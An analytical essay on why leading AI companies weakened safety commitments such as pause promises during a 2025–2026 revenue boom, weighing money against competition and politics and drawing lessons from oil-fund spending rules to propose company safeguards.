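Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training in February 2026, after its revenue had grown twelvefold in a year. By then its rivals' models were nearly as good as its own, AI models had become far more dangerous than in 2023, and the US military was pressing the company to lift its limits on the use of Claude. Any of these could have caused the change, so the growth in revenue is not enough to show that money was the cause.

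### Four other explanations

Anthropic itself gave competition as its reason, and the leading companies are very close. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), four of them were within 25 points of each other in March 2026 on Arena, a ranking based on people's votes for the better of two models' answers. Anthropic had 1,503 points and OpenAI 1,481, which under the usual formula for such ratings means people would prefer Anthropic's answer over OpenAI's only about 53% of the time.

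The other three explanations are that models outgrew the early rules, that governments applied pressure, and that companies became too large for their old ways of working. Each leads us to expect something different.

| Main cause | What we should see |
| --- | --- |
| Windfall | The largest losses where income or share value rose most, even among companies with the same rivals |
| Competition | Similar losses at companies with and without new wealth, soon after rivals catch up, and a return of the rule if rivals accept it too |
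| Models outgrew the rules | Changes when a model nears a limit in the rules, with some rules becoming stricter |
| Political pressure | Changes soon after official demands, mainly in rules that officials care about, with differences between countries |
| Company size | The same weaknesses at companies that grew large long before the boom, in line with headcount rather than income |

### Did the changes follow the money?

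Some of the weaknesses appeared before most of the money arrived. OpenAI's directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, before the product had earned anything. Anthropic loosened its numerical limits in October 2024, before its twelvefold growth in 2025.

The draft safety framework of xAI, which makes the Grok models, set specific limits on dangerous capabilities, but the final version of August 2025 left them out, perhaps because one of the company's models had already exceeded them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) noted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that Grok 4, released a month earlier, had hacking abilities beyond the draft's limits. Keeping those limits would have obliged xAI to act on a model it was already selling. The company may therefore also have had a commercial motive, but that motive came from one product and could have existed without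 a boom.

Money could still have caused changes that came before the revenue did, because people also respond to money they expect. Investors were paying for OpenAI's future income long before the company earned it. But rising income doesn't weaken every check, since Anthropic's trust gained its board majority and OpenAI paused some training while both companies' revenues were growing fast.

### Do companies with larger windfalls have weaker institutions?

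Two sets of scores allow a rough comparison. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collects evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts then grade each company in the areas they know best, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converts the letter grades to numbers (an A is 4.0 and an F is 0), averages them within each area, and then averages the six areas.

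Stelling and colleagues, who work at SaferAI, scored only the text of twelve companies' safety frameworks. They gave each framework between 0% and 100% on 65 criteria, weighted by importance. A firm promise earned more than a phrase such as "may consider". They scored a version of Anthropic's policy from before the company dropped the pause.

The table adds the index's previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

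| Company | Index, December 2025 | Index, July 2026 | Change | Framework score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | 20% |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | 21% |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | No framework |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | No framework |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | 16% |
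| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | No framework |
| Microsoft | Not graded | Not graded | | 18% |

Anthropic and OpenAI, whose windfalls are the best documented in this record, come first on both measures. We would expect the opposite if windfalls simply weakened safety institutions, but this is weak evidence against that explanation. Both companies began with safety as a stated purpose, so their checks were probably stronger than other companies' before the money came. Money also pays for the staff who write detailed policies, and both studies rely heavily on what companies publish.

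Not answering the institute's survey also lowers a company's score. xAI skipped the survey for the first time in 2026, which may explain part of its fall. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that several of the experts are well known for their concern about advanced AI. It also quoted an objection from the French developer Mistral, which came last, that the index penalizes companies that let customers run and modify their models themselves.

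The two studies also rate some companies differently. Meta's framework scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind's, but Meta scores far lower on the index. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments, while broader ratings also count things like published safety research.

### Why a high rank can hide erosion

A rank compares companies with each other at one moment. If a company with ten strong safety rules drops four, it still ranks first as long as no rival has more than five.

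An absolute score can also fail to reflect a loss. Between the two editions, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, yet its overall score barely changed and its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B−. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but reviewers also credited the company with detailed risk thresholds and plans for outside review. When an expert combines many indicators into one grade, new paperwork can offset the loss of the power to stop training. The Future of Life Institute had also added two indicators and a reviewer since the previous edition, so small changes in the scores mean little.

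Comparing changes is still better than comparing ranks, because it allows for companies' different starting points. Google and Meta were rich from advertising before the AI boom, and they compete with Anthropic and OpenAI. If a windfall does extra damage, the scores of Anthropic and OpenAI should have fallen further than those of Google DeepMind and Meta:

extra effect = (average change at Anthropic and OpenAI) − (average change at Google DeepMind and Meta)

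That gives −0.02 − 0.075, or about −0.1, roughly a third of the step from a C+ to a C. The result depends entirely on Meta, which had just published a fuller framework. Against Google DeepMind alone, the two newly rich companies did slightly better. Data from four companies over about half a year is too limited to answer the question, but nothing here suggests a large effect.

The pause promises are more informative than the scores. The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Google and Meta were already rich before the boom, so sudden wealth can't be a necessary cause. The pattern also counts against the rentier effect, which should have been weaker at Google. It doesn't rule out the rising cost of delay as an explanation, since that probably affects Google's AI products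 too.

### What the other companies add

Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, three leading Chinese developers, have never published a safety framework, so there is no such commitment that outsiders could see weaken. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had agreed to publish one. The institute attributes much of these companies' ratings to Chinese regulation rather than to their own initiative. Their low scores show that a company's published safeguards can be thin from the start, but they are little evidence of how windfalls affect safeguards.

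Microsoft helps separate the effect of company size from that of sudden success, since it was very large long before the boom. Stelling and colleagues scored it highest of the twelve companies for naming the executives responsible for each risk (75%) and for internal audit (50%), but gave it only 18% overall. Google DeepMind and Meta, which are also part of very large corporations, scored 12% and 15% for governance, compared with 49% for Anthropic. Size seems to bring some formal procedures but doesn't reliably make safety institutions stronger or weaker.

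The same study helps test the idea that companies lack good rules because the technology is so new. A company that copied the best existing rule on every criterion would score 75% for governance but only 39% for analyzing risks. Nobody yet knows how to measure some AI dangers, which partly excuses vague limits. Companies have less excuse for lacking an audit or a risk committee, because at least one competitor already has each.

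### Do checks recover when growth slows?

AI companies have had too little slow growth for us to separate the effect of money from the effects of rivalry, rising risk and politics. Anthropic's revenue was still rising fast in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's was flat for only about two months. In that time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers and also let outside assessors into the company.

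In the metal mines, the effect of a price rise on injuries had almost disappeared after a year. If AI companies shorten tests because of the cost of delay, tests should likewise lengthen within about a year of sales slowing. But rules that a company wrote to suit the boom may stay weak after it ends. A shortage of cash may also lead a company to cut its tests, as coal mines took more risks when prices fell. Anthropic would therefore be a better case to study than OpenAI if Anthropic's growth slows as it expects, because it has enough cash to wait.

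The effect of slower growth also depends on whether it hits one company or the whole industry. A single company that falls behind has more reason to rush. If demand slowed across the industry, delay would cost every company less in current sales, so the windfall explanation implies longer tests everywhere. Companies could still compete for a much larger future prize, however.

### What reasons did decision-makers give?

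Most of the stated reasons for weakening the pause promises concern rivals. Anthropic cited its rivals, and OpenAI's framework includes a clause about rivals' releases. One of the institute's reviewers saw a similar condition in the frameworks of "all the developers".

These statements deserve some doubt, because an executive who weakened a rule to protect a share price would be unlikely to say so, and blaming rivals makes the decision sound necessary. One way to check the explanation is to see whether the company supports a rule that binds everyone, as it should if it gave up its own only because others wouldn't follow it.

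The evidence on that point is mixed. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind expressed support for slowing or pausing AI development under some conditions. The Future of Life Institute observed that each proposal requires companies in several countries to stop at once, and that none specifies what would start or end a pause. Because nobody has drafted such an agreement, supporting one commits a company to very little. The institute also found that reassuring statements by leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI didn't match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation.

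OpenAI said it restructured in 2025 because it needed more capital, and SoftBank's funding terms support that explanation, but needing more capital is different from having too much.

Political pressure has worked in both directions. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on Claude, while the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta reversed their bans on military use. These companies had very different windfalls, so government demand explains the reversals better than new wealth does, although defense contracts also bring in money.

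A safety law could encourage weaker promises. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own safety framework, so a vague promise carries less legal risk than a firm one. This incentive probably had little to do with Anthropic's decision in February 2026. The maximum fine was less than Anthropic then earned in half an hour, and the company had published a separate compliance document two months earlier.

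### How extra money affects a race

Economic theory offers another way to separate money from rivalry. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that compete to build AGI first. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe ("doom"). Winning is extremely valuable, and doom harms every company no matter which one causes it.

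A simplified example shows why companies might race even when they expect to regret the result. Let V be the value of winning, L the loss from doom and d the chance of doom, whoever wins. Then

value of winning the race = (1 − d)V − dL

value if a rival wins = −dL

If V is 100, L is 300 and d is 0.3, winning is worth 70 − 90 = −20, so everyone would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a rival's victory is worth −90, so a company that thinks its rivals will continue would rather win.

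In the full model, each company puts a larger share of its resources into speed as the number of competitors grows. Above a critical number of companies, the expected value of achieving AGI becomes negative, but the companies still race.

More resources per company always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk of doom depends on the same critical number of competitors. When there are fewer competitors than that, extra resources can make the outcome safer because each company can put more into safety as well as speed, according to a summary by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026). Above that number, extra resources make the outcome more dangerous.

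Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 70 for speed and 30 for safety. A windfall raises its total to 150. In a small field it might use 95 for speed and 55 for safety, while in a crowded one it might use 130 and 20. Speed rises both times, but safety spending rises only in the small field. (These numbers are invented to show the pattern.)

If this is right, whether money weakens safety depends on how many companies are racing. Nobody has measured whether today's industry is above or below the critical number. The model also treats each company as a single decision-maker, with no board or safety team that could object, so while it can explain why a company spends less on safety, it can't explain why a committee loses its power.

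Theorists don't agree about competition either. In an earlier model, Polborn (2025) found that danger arises once there are two competitors, and that adding more makes companies less reckless. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found that rivalry can lead companies to release too early, or to wait too long while others take the first risks.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to quantify rivalry with a model of three racing companies. In the model, they get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common speed limit, chosen in the companies' joint interest, would extend this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. The companies race because each wants the commercial prize and bears only part of the danger it creates. If the contest for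 the prize is removed before the second cause, over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common limit closes. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the initial risk is 25%.

Much of the contest's importance comes from how Gan set up the model. Gan assumed that racing companies put half their compute into research, then made the contest strong enough to produce that result. Current sales don't affect companies' choices in the model, so it can't compare rivalry with a windfall. But it suggests that political agreements may not address the main problem. In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits, but it has no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan expects the audits could reduce risk but wouldn't slow the race.

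### Amoral drift

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, locates the pressure inside the company, whereas racing models locate it outside. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to give up social commitments over time. In their example, a bidder offers to buy a clean company and make it more profitable by polluting. Each small shareholder knows that one vote won't decide the outcome, so even those who dislike pollution sell. Directors who want to keep control therefore start polluting before a bidder appears.

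OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards from shareholders, but the chapter argues that shareholders were the wrong group to worry about. Both companies gave large stakes to employees and suppliers of compute, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders". An ordinary investor can only sell, but researchers or a cloud supplier can cripple an AI company by leaving. People on a fixed salary usually prefer a cautious employer, because they lose their jobs if it fails and gain little if it succeeds. Stock gives them a reason to favor risk, and skilled AI staff can easily find other jobs if the company fails.

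The chapter's main example is the employee revolt that returned Sam Altman to OpenAI in 2023, but the chapter acknowledges that its account of what happened is speculative.

Amoral drift is a form of the windfall explanation in which the value of people's shares, rather than the company's income, weakens safety. Unlike the race models, it implies that safety would suffer even at a company with no rivals. It also implies less drift at Google DeepMind, where the value of employees' Alphabet stock depends on many other businesses. Google DeepMind abandoned its pause promise anyway, so amoral drift can't be the whole explanation.

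### How much of the record each explanation covers

Money best explains two changes, both at OpenAI. An investor's funding depended on the 2025 restructuring, and employees had valuable stock at stake when they reversed the board's decision in 2023. Competition best explains the loss of the pause promises at four companies and OpenAI's clause about rivals. Growing danger best explains OpenAI's pause in August 2026 and may have contributed to Anthropic's looser limits in 2024. Politics explains the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models and probably much of the change on military use. Company size explains little. Money and competition explain OpenAI's shorter tests about equally well.

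This is a judgment about which cause has the most evidence. The causes can't be given separate shares of the effect, because they can multiply each other. Suppose a delay affects $100 million of sales and rivals would take 10% of them, a cost of $10 million. After a boom, the delay affects $1 billion of sales and closer rivals would take 50%, a cost of $500 million. The cost would have been $50 million without the boom, or $100 million without the closer rivals, so removing either change would have prevented more than 80% of the increase. A windfall could therefore matter a great deal even where everyone cites competition as the reason.

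Separating the effect of money from that of rivalry would require records that companies mostly keep private. For each release, a researcher would need to know how long testing lasted, what sales the company expected, how strong the nearest rival model was, and how much stock the people who made the decision held. Minutes written at the time would be better evidence of their reasons than later interviews.

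The most useful cases are ones where money and rivalry change separately. If a company with a clear technical lead shortened its tests as sales surged, that would point to money. Google DeepMind offers the reverse case, because its parent has plenty of cash whether or not a particular model succeeds. If it shortened its tests whenever a competitor caught up, even while its AI sales were flat, competition would be the likelier cause.

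## Setting rules for the money

If money is part of the reason a safety check weakens, a company can decide in advance what to do with it. Governments with oil and mineral income have tried this for half a century. Many keep the income in a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) and adopt a spending rule for withdrawals. Some of these rules have lasted through several booms, but politicians rewrote or ignored others within a few years.

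### Norway spends the return

Norwegian law requires the state to deposit all of its net cash flow from petroleum in the Government Pension Fund Global, and only parliament can take money out. Since 2001, a guideline has limited withdrawals, over time, to the fund's expected return after inflation. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Norwegian Fiscal Policy Framework* (2022) explains that this preserves the fund's real value for later generations. The ministry first estimated that return at 4% and lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017.

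The 2026 budget shows how the rule works. In the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal policy in 2026*, the fund starts the year at 20,500 billion kroner, so 3% would be 615 billion. The government proposed to spend 579.4 billion, or 2.8%. It stayed below 3% because the ministry estimates that if spending is 2.7% in normal years, higher spending in crises will bring the average to 3%. Planned spending rose by 45 billion kroner from the previous year, even though the ministry expected the state's oil cash flow to fall by 142 billion. The amount the government can spend depends on the size of the fund, so one good or bad year for oil has little immediate effect.

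The rule also allows extra spending in emergencies. Norway spent 3.6% of the fund in 2021, during the pandemic, and planned to spend 2.6% in 2022, according to the pensions magazine IPE. For 2027, the government proposed spending 608.4 billion kroner, which Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026) put at 2.7% of the fund. A budget deal in November added 7.4 billion kroner, as Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026) reported, but that is only about 0.03% of the fund.

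Norway's spending has grown even though the government has kept to its rule. In *Norway Selected Issues*, a paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Vargas (2025) expected the deficit that the fund covers to reach about 13% of the mainland economy in 2025, nearly three times its level in 2010. The limit is 3% of the fund, so when the fund grows by 3,000 billion kroner, as the ministry expected it to in 2023, the limit rises by 90 billion a year. Vargas also cites research suggesting that Norwegian budgets have followed commodity prices more closely since the rule began. He recommends adding a direct limit on spending.

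### Chile's experts and Alaska's dividend

Chile earns much of its windfall income from copper. Since 2001, its governments have set a target for the structural balance, which is what the budget balance would be if copper sold at its long-run price and the economy were at its normal level. Outside experts estimate the long-run price. Suppose they put it at $3 a pound, copper sells for $4, and the state earns income on 3 billion pounds. The government budgets as if it had received $9 billion and saves the other $3 billion. If the price falls to $2, it can spend $3 billion more than it receives.

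The rule worked well in the copper boom of the mid-2000s. Chile saved heavily despite protests, then drew about $9 billion from its stabilization fund during the recession of 2009. The rule has worked less well since. Each president chooses the target, and the government missed its targets in 2023 and 2024. The experts can stop a finance minister from assuming a convenient copper price, but they can't make the government meet the target.

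Alaskans amended their constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a permanent fund. The state may invest the principal but not spend it. Changing this rule takes a two-thirds vote in each house of the legislature and a majority of voters, and the protection has held. But the legislature can spend the fund's earnings by an ordinary majority.

Since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from those earnings, which gave almost everyone a reason to guard the fund. In a 1999 advisory vote, more than 80% of voters opposed using the earnings to pay for government. Then oil income collapsed. The governor cut the dividend by about half in 2016, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. In 2018 the legislature began using the earnings, which were the unprotected part of the fund, for the general budget, up to a percentage that it can change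 by passing another law.

### Four rules that gave way

To win the World Bank's support for a pipeline to export its oil, Chad passed a law in 1999 that reserved 10% of its direct oil income for future generations and most of the rest for priorities such as health and education. The pipeline opened in 2003. By early 2006, Chad had abolished the future generations fund, added security to the list of priorities and doubled the share the government could spend freely. The World Bank suspended its loans, accepted a compromise that summer, and withdrew in 2008 after Chad repaid it early. The bank had most of its influence before the pipeline was built, just as donors and safety researchers have most of theirs before an AI company has customers.

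The Canadian province of Alberta began putting 30% of its resource income into a savings fund in 1976. It didn't need the approval of a court or voters to halve the share in the early 1980s, or to stop regular deposits in 1987 after the oil price crashed.

Nigeria's Excess Crude Account, set up in 2004, collected the extra oil income earned when the oil price exceeded the one assumed in the budget. State governors argued that the constitution entitled them to their share immediately. The account held about $20 billion in late 2008 and less than $4 billion by mid-2010. Falling oil prices explain part of the drop, but the account also resembles the shared pool in Lane and Tornell's model of voracity, because any money one governor left in it was available to the others.

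Timor-Leste's 2005 law is closer to Norway's. The government calculates a sustainable income of 3% of its petroleum wealth, counting both the fund and the oil still in the ground. Parliament may approve more if the government explains why this serves the country's long-term interests, and parliament has done so almost every year since 2009. Anyone can see the excess in the budget. Exceeding 3% became normal because the law doesn't limit the excess or require the government to return below 3%.

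### Guyana's three formulas

Guyana passed its first oil fund law in January 2019, before production began, and replaced it in December 2021, according to the Bank of Guyana's *Quarterly Report* (2026). There was a good case for replacing it. The Guyana Chronicle's *Amended NRF withdrawal rule, revised debt ceilings before the House for approval* reports that the Inter-American Development Bank had called the first law's withdrawal formula one of the most complex in the world. Critics also thought it gave the finance minister too much discretion.

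Under the simpler 2021 formula, News Room reported, the government could take all of the first $500 million, 75% of the second, 50% of the third, 25% of the fourth, 5% of the fifth and 3% of anything more. In 2024, parliament raised the limits to 100% of the first $1 billion deposited in the previous year, 95% of the second, 90% of the third, 85% of the fourth, 50% of the fifth and 10% above that. The table applies both formulas to actual deposits.

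| Deposits | Limit under the 2021 formula | Limit under the 2024 formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $2.47 billion (all of 2025) | $1.27 billion | $2.37 billion |
| $5.14 billion (January to October 2026) | $1.35 billion | $4.21 billion |

The government said the change would let it build infrastructure faster, which is a serious argument in a poor country where a good road may earn more than a foreign bond. A defense in the Guyana Times was less convincing because it called the withdrawal rate "virtually unchanged", when by its own figures the limit on $6 billion had risen from 23% to just under 75%.

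How parliament made the change also matters. The Parliament of Guyana's *Fiscal Enactments (Amendment) Bill 2024* (2024) put the new formula in clause 12 of 14, among changes to income tax, value-added tax and customs. It also raised the ceilings on government debt, doubling the domestic one, according to Stabroek News' *Opposition blasts gov’t for move on NRF $$* (2024). Extra borrowing can cancel out the oil money a government saves.

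In 2025, Guyana's oil fund took in $2.51 billion and the government withdrew $2.46 billion. Kaieteur News' *Guyana earned US$2.5B from oil in 2025, withdrew $2.4B* (2026) noted that the fund's annual report did not explain how the government had used the money. The government responds that withdrawals go into the general budget, where nobody can trace each dollar.

Guyana's oil income then surged. The fund received $3.88 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than the $2.74 billion budgeted for the whole year (The Rio Times' *Guyana Oil Earnings Reach US$3.88 Billion* (2026)), and a record $1.26 billion in October (The Rio Times' *Guyana Oil Fund Takes Record US$1.26B Month* (2026)). The legal limit on withdrawals for 2027 will therefore be at least $4.2 billion. The government had planned to withdraw $2.62 billion that year, and OilNOW's *Guyana plans to raise annual withdrawals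 from oil fund to US$4.3 billion* shows that it did not expect to reach the $4.2 billion level until 2029.

The current formula hasn't yet faced the strongest pressure to change it. Deposits now exceed $5 billion a year, so the government must save 90% of any further income and has more to gain from a fourth formula than it had before.

### What the surviving rules had in common

| Rule | Who could change or exceed it | Did one public number show a breach? | Who gained from keeping it | Emergency clause | Result |
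| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Norway | Parliament, by ordinary majority | Yes | Exporters, future pensioners | Yes, with a gradual return | Held, but spending grew |
| Chile | The president, who sets the target | Yes, though a complicated one | The public, in a slump | Yes, savings for bad years | Held in the 2000s, later missed |
| Alaska, principal | Two thirds of the legislature, plus voters | Yes | Residents, through the dividend | None, but earnings were available | Held |
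| Alaska, earnings | Legislature, by ordinary majority | Yes, from 2018 | Residents, while the dividend lasted | None needed | Spent on government |
| Chad | A parliament loyal to the president | No, it set several shares | A foreign lender, future citizens | No | Rewritten |
| Alberta | Legislature, by ordinary majority | Yes | Few current voters | No | Deposits stopped |
| Nigeria | President and governors, by bargaining | No | The federal finance ministry | No clear one | Drained |
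| Timor-Leste | Parliament, by ordinary majority | Yes | Future citizens | Yes, but without limits | Exceeded almost every year |
| Guyana | Parliament, by ordinary majority | Yes for withdrawals, no for their use | Future citizens | Yes, for natural disasters | Loosened |

The rules held best where people with influence at the time would have lost something if the rules failed. Future citizens had no votes in Chad or Guyana, and the World Bank lost its influence once the oil was flowing. A rule can last even if it is easy to change, as in Norway, where parliament could drop the 3% guideline at any time but hasn't. A clear public number isn't enough to make a rule last, as Timor-Leste shows.

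Emergency clauses helped when they also specified how to return to the normal rule. Norway's guideline has such a clause. Alberta had none and ended its deposits when its income fell. A clause allowing a temporary suspension might have preserved the rule. The table's nine rows are too few to show which feature matters most, especially since Norway had strong institutions before it had oil.

### Do careful governments simply adopt rules?

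Suppose careful governments overspend in two years out of ten and careless ones in six out of ten, with or without a rule. If only the careful governments adopt a rule, countries with rules will overspend a third as often as those without, even though the rule has no effect.

Davis, Ossowski and colleagues found signs of this in a 2001 IMF study, *Stabilization and Savings Funds for Nonrenewable Resources*. In some countries with funds, government spending followed resource income less closely, but that was already true before the funds were created. Sugawara found more favorable evidence for funds in *From Volatility to Stability in Expenditure* (2014), which covered 68 resource-rich countries from 1988 to 2012. Spending was about 13% less volatile in countries with a stabilization fund, though steadier spending isn't necessarily lower or more honest.

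Research on fiscal rules, most of it outside oil states, has the same difficulty. Heinemann, Moessinger and Yeter (2018) combined the results of 30 studies and found that rules seemed to reduce deficits, but the evidence was weaker in studies that accounted for careful governments being more likely to adopt rules. Francesca Caselli and Julien Reynaud (2020) used the spread of rules among neighboring countries to isolate the effect of having one. They found no clear effect for the average rule, but better budgets under well-designed ones.

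The same doubt would apply to an AI company's rule, because a company that reserves compute for safety may be one that would have protected that compute without a rule. But the statistics suggest that the details of a rule matter more than announcing one.

### A company version

The three rules below apply these lessons to an AI company. Nobody has tested them together, and the percentages are only illustrations. Suppose the company's revenue and compute both grow by 20% a quarter. Over six quarters, revenue rises from $10 billion to $24.9 billion, and compute reaches 100 units in the latest quarter.

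**A share of compute.** The company reserves 10% of its average compute over the last four quarters for safety work. Unlike OpenAI's 2023 pledge of a fixed amount, this grows with the company. But an average of past quarters falls behind during a boom. If g is growth per quarter and s is the promised share, safety work actually receives

s × [(1 + g)⁻¹ + (1 + g)⁻² + (1 + g)⁻³ + (1 + g)⁻⁴] / 4

of current compute. At 20% growth, the 10% promise is worth 6.5%, and at 45% growth it is worth 4.3%. In a slump the average has the opposite effect and protects safety work from sudden cuts. A better rule would therefore guarantee whichever is larger, 10% of the trailing average or 8% of current compute. When the example company grows to 120 units next quarter, safety work would get 9.6 units instead of 7.8.

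**A reserve for delay.** The company puts 5% of revenue into a reserve that it can use only when it holds back a model on safety grounds. Suppose a 90-day delay costs one quarter's growth, as the earlier estimate for Anthropic assumed. In the first quarter, a delay would cost $2 billion and the reserve would hold only $0.5 billion. After six quarters, the cost and the reserve would both be about $5.0 billion. A company has to start early, because the cost of delay grows while the reserve builds up.

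Anthropic already has enough cash to wait out a delay, so it would use the reserve mainly for internal accounting. The reserve could credit product divisions with the sales they had planned, so that their managers didn't miss targets or lose bonuses. At OpenAI, where cash is tighter, the reserve could also pay bills, but only if the company had filled it while revenue was still growing. The reserve could not compensate shareholders of either company for a fall in the share price.

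**Slower vesting.** Stock vests when an employee gains full ownership of it. Suppose the person who approves releases holds $10 million of stock. A launch will raise the share price by 4%, but there is a 5% chance that the model has a hidden fault that would later halve the price. If the launch were delayed by 90 days, the company would find and repair the fault.

If the stock vests in 60 days and the approver sells it then, launching now brings $400,000, while waiting brings nothing. If it vests in three years, launching now brings $140,000, which is $400,000 minus an expected loss of $260,000 (5% of half of $10.4 million). Waiting brings the full $400,000, or $300,000 if rivals take a quarter of the gain during the delay, so the approver does better by waiting. Longer vesting works only for faults that would lower the share price, so it doesn't protect against harms that the company would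 never have to pay for.

### How managers could get around the rules

The easiest way to evade the compute rule is to relabel commercial work as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer in some respects, but customers also pay for it, so the company would do it anyway. If managers reclassify four units of such work as safety, the published share stays at 8% while the real share falls to 4.7%. If the company also counted monitoring toward the 8%, and its detectors used as much compute as OpenAI's, it might have little left for research.

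| Rule | How managers could get around it | What would make that harder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of compute | Relabel product work; offer old chips or unpopular hours; postpone the allocation to the end of the year | Someone outside the product divisions classifies the work; the company values compute at its rental price and reports research and monitoring separately each quarter |
| Reserve for delay | Charge ordinary engineering delays to it; borrow against it; keep deposits at a level that suited smaller revenue | The body that can halt a release also approves payments; the company reports the reserve after subtracting any debt secured on it |
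| Slower vesting | Pay cash bonuses for launches; let approvers borrow against or hedge their shares; move the real decision to someone outside the rule | The rule covers everyone who can overrule an approver, and bans hedging and launch bonuses |

Slower vesting also gives staff more stock to lose if they resign in protest. People who leave after raising a safety concern should therefore keep their stock on the original schedule.

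Guyana's experience suggests that directors should vote on any change to the rules separately, so that it can't pass inside a larger budget, and that the change should take effect only after a year, so that the managers who want the money can't use it at once. An emergency clause might let the company borrow up to a fifth of the safety compute for one quarter and require it to return the same amount within the next two quarters. The borrowed compute should still appear in the published figure. Norway's budget similarly counted its support for Ukraine as fund spending, although the finance minister argued that the extra money wouldn't affect the economy at home because Norway would spend it abroad (NewsinEnglish.no).

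A company could also imitate Alaska's dividend by giving outside researchers part of the reserved compute. They would notice a cut immediately and could complain without risking their jobs. One risk, as in Alaska, is that recipients may defend their own share more strongly than the fund behind it.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies promise, before they are rich, to donate a large part of any extremely large profits. A conference version with the same title (O'Keefe, 2020) defined these as profits that a company couldn't earn without fundamental, economically transformative advances in AI. The donations would be used to benefit humanity broadly, with particular attention to harms from the AI that produced the profits.

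It is clever to ask for the promise early, when such profits seem unlikely for any one company and the expected cost is low, because executives may sign something they would refuse once the money had arrived. But Chad also made its promise before its money came, so an early promise needs someone who can still enforce it later. The clause would have no effect yet at Anthropic, which reported an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026.

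Even an enforceable clause would not protect a safety check, because it only governs profits made after a release. Suppose a company must donate 20% of profits above $1 trillion a year, and skipping a test would raise its profits from $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion. Skipping the test would be worth $100 billion to shareholders without the clause and $80 billion with it, which is still an enormous incentive. Only a rate close to 100%, like OpenAI's former cap on investors' returns, would remove that incentive, and only for profits above the threshold.

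Under the clause, the donations' recipients would also stand to gain $20 billion from the shortcut, a conflict of interest like the one the OpenAI Foundation's stake creates. A company that adopts a windfall clause should therefore keep the recipients out of release decisions.

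## Giving decisions to people who do not share the gains

A reserve for delay or a protected share of compute lasts only as long as the people who would profit from using them for something else can't change the rule. In Guyana, the government wanted to spend more oil income and had the votes to rewrite the limit. A company can guard against this by giving the decision to people who gain nothing from a launch, though they also need enough power to enforce a refusal.

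### A checklist for oversight bodies

An oversight body's power depends on six things: whom it can appoint and remove, what it can veto, what information it receives, what it can spend, who can change its powers, and who can enforce them. A boom strains the last two most, because people who can't persuade the body's members may try to change its powers instead. In the table below, the OpenAI column draws mainly on the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

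| Question | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whom can it appoint and remove? | Four of seven directors, with further approval needed for one seat | All the company's directors |
| What can it veto? | Some risk reports, but not a release as such | Any release, through its Safety and Security Committee; also a sale of the company or a change to its mission |
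| What does it hear? | Regular briefings, and outside reviews that it can demand | The committee's chair can attend every company board meeting and receives all the board's safety information |
| What can it spend? | Worth asking: how much trustees have for their own experts | The company must supply reasonable staff and resources free of charge |
| Who can change its powers? | Founders and employees together, as Mowshowitz reads the filing | Mostly the foundation itself, with 21 days' notice to California's attorney general for major changes |
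| Who can enforce them? | Trustees, the company, the founders' holding company and very large shareholders | The attorneys general of California and Delaware |

OpenAI's foundation has the stronger formal powers, and its safety committee has used them. Not For Private Gain (2026) reported that Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had delayed others by asking for more data. Kolter also said that nobody had pushed back. The public doesn't know when these delays happened or how long they lasted, so they may have done OpenAI very little harm.

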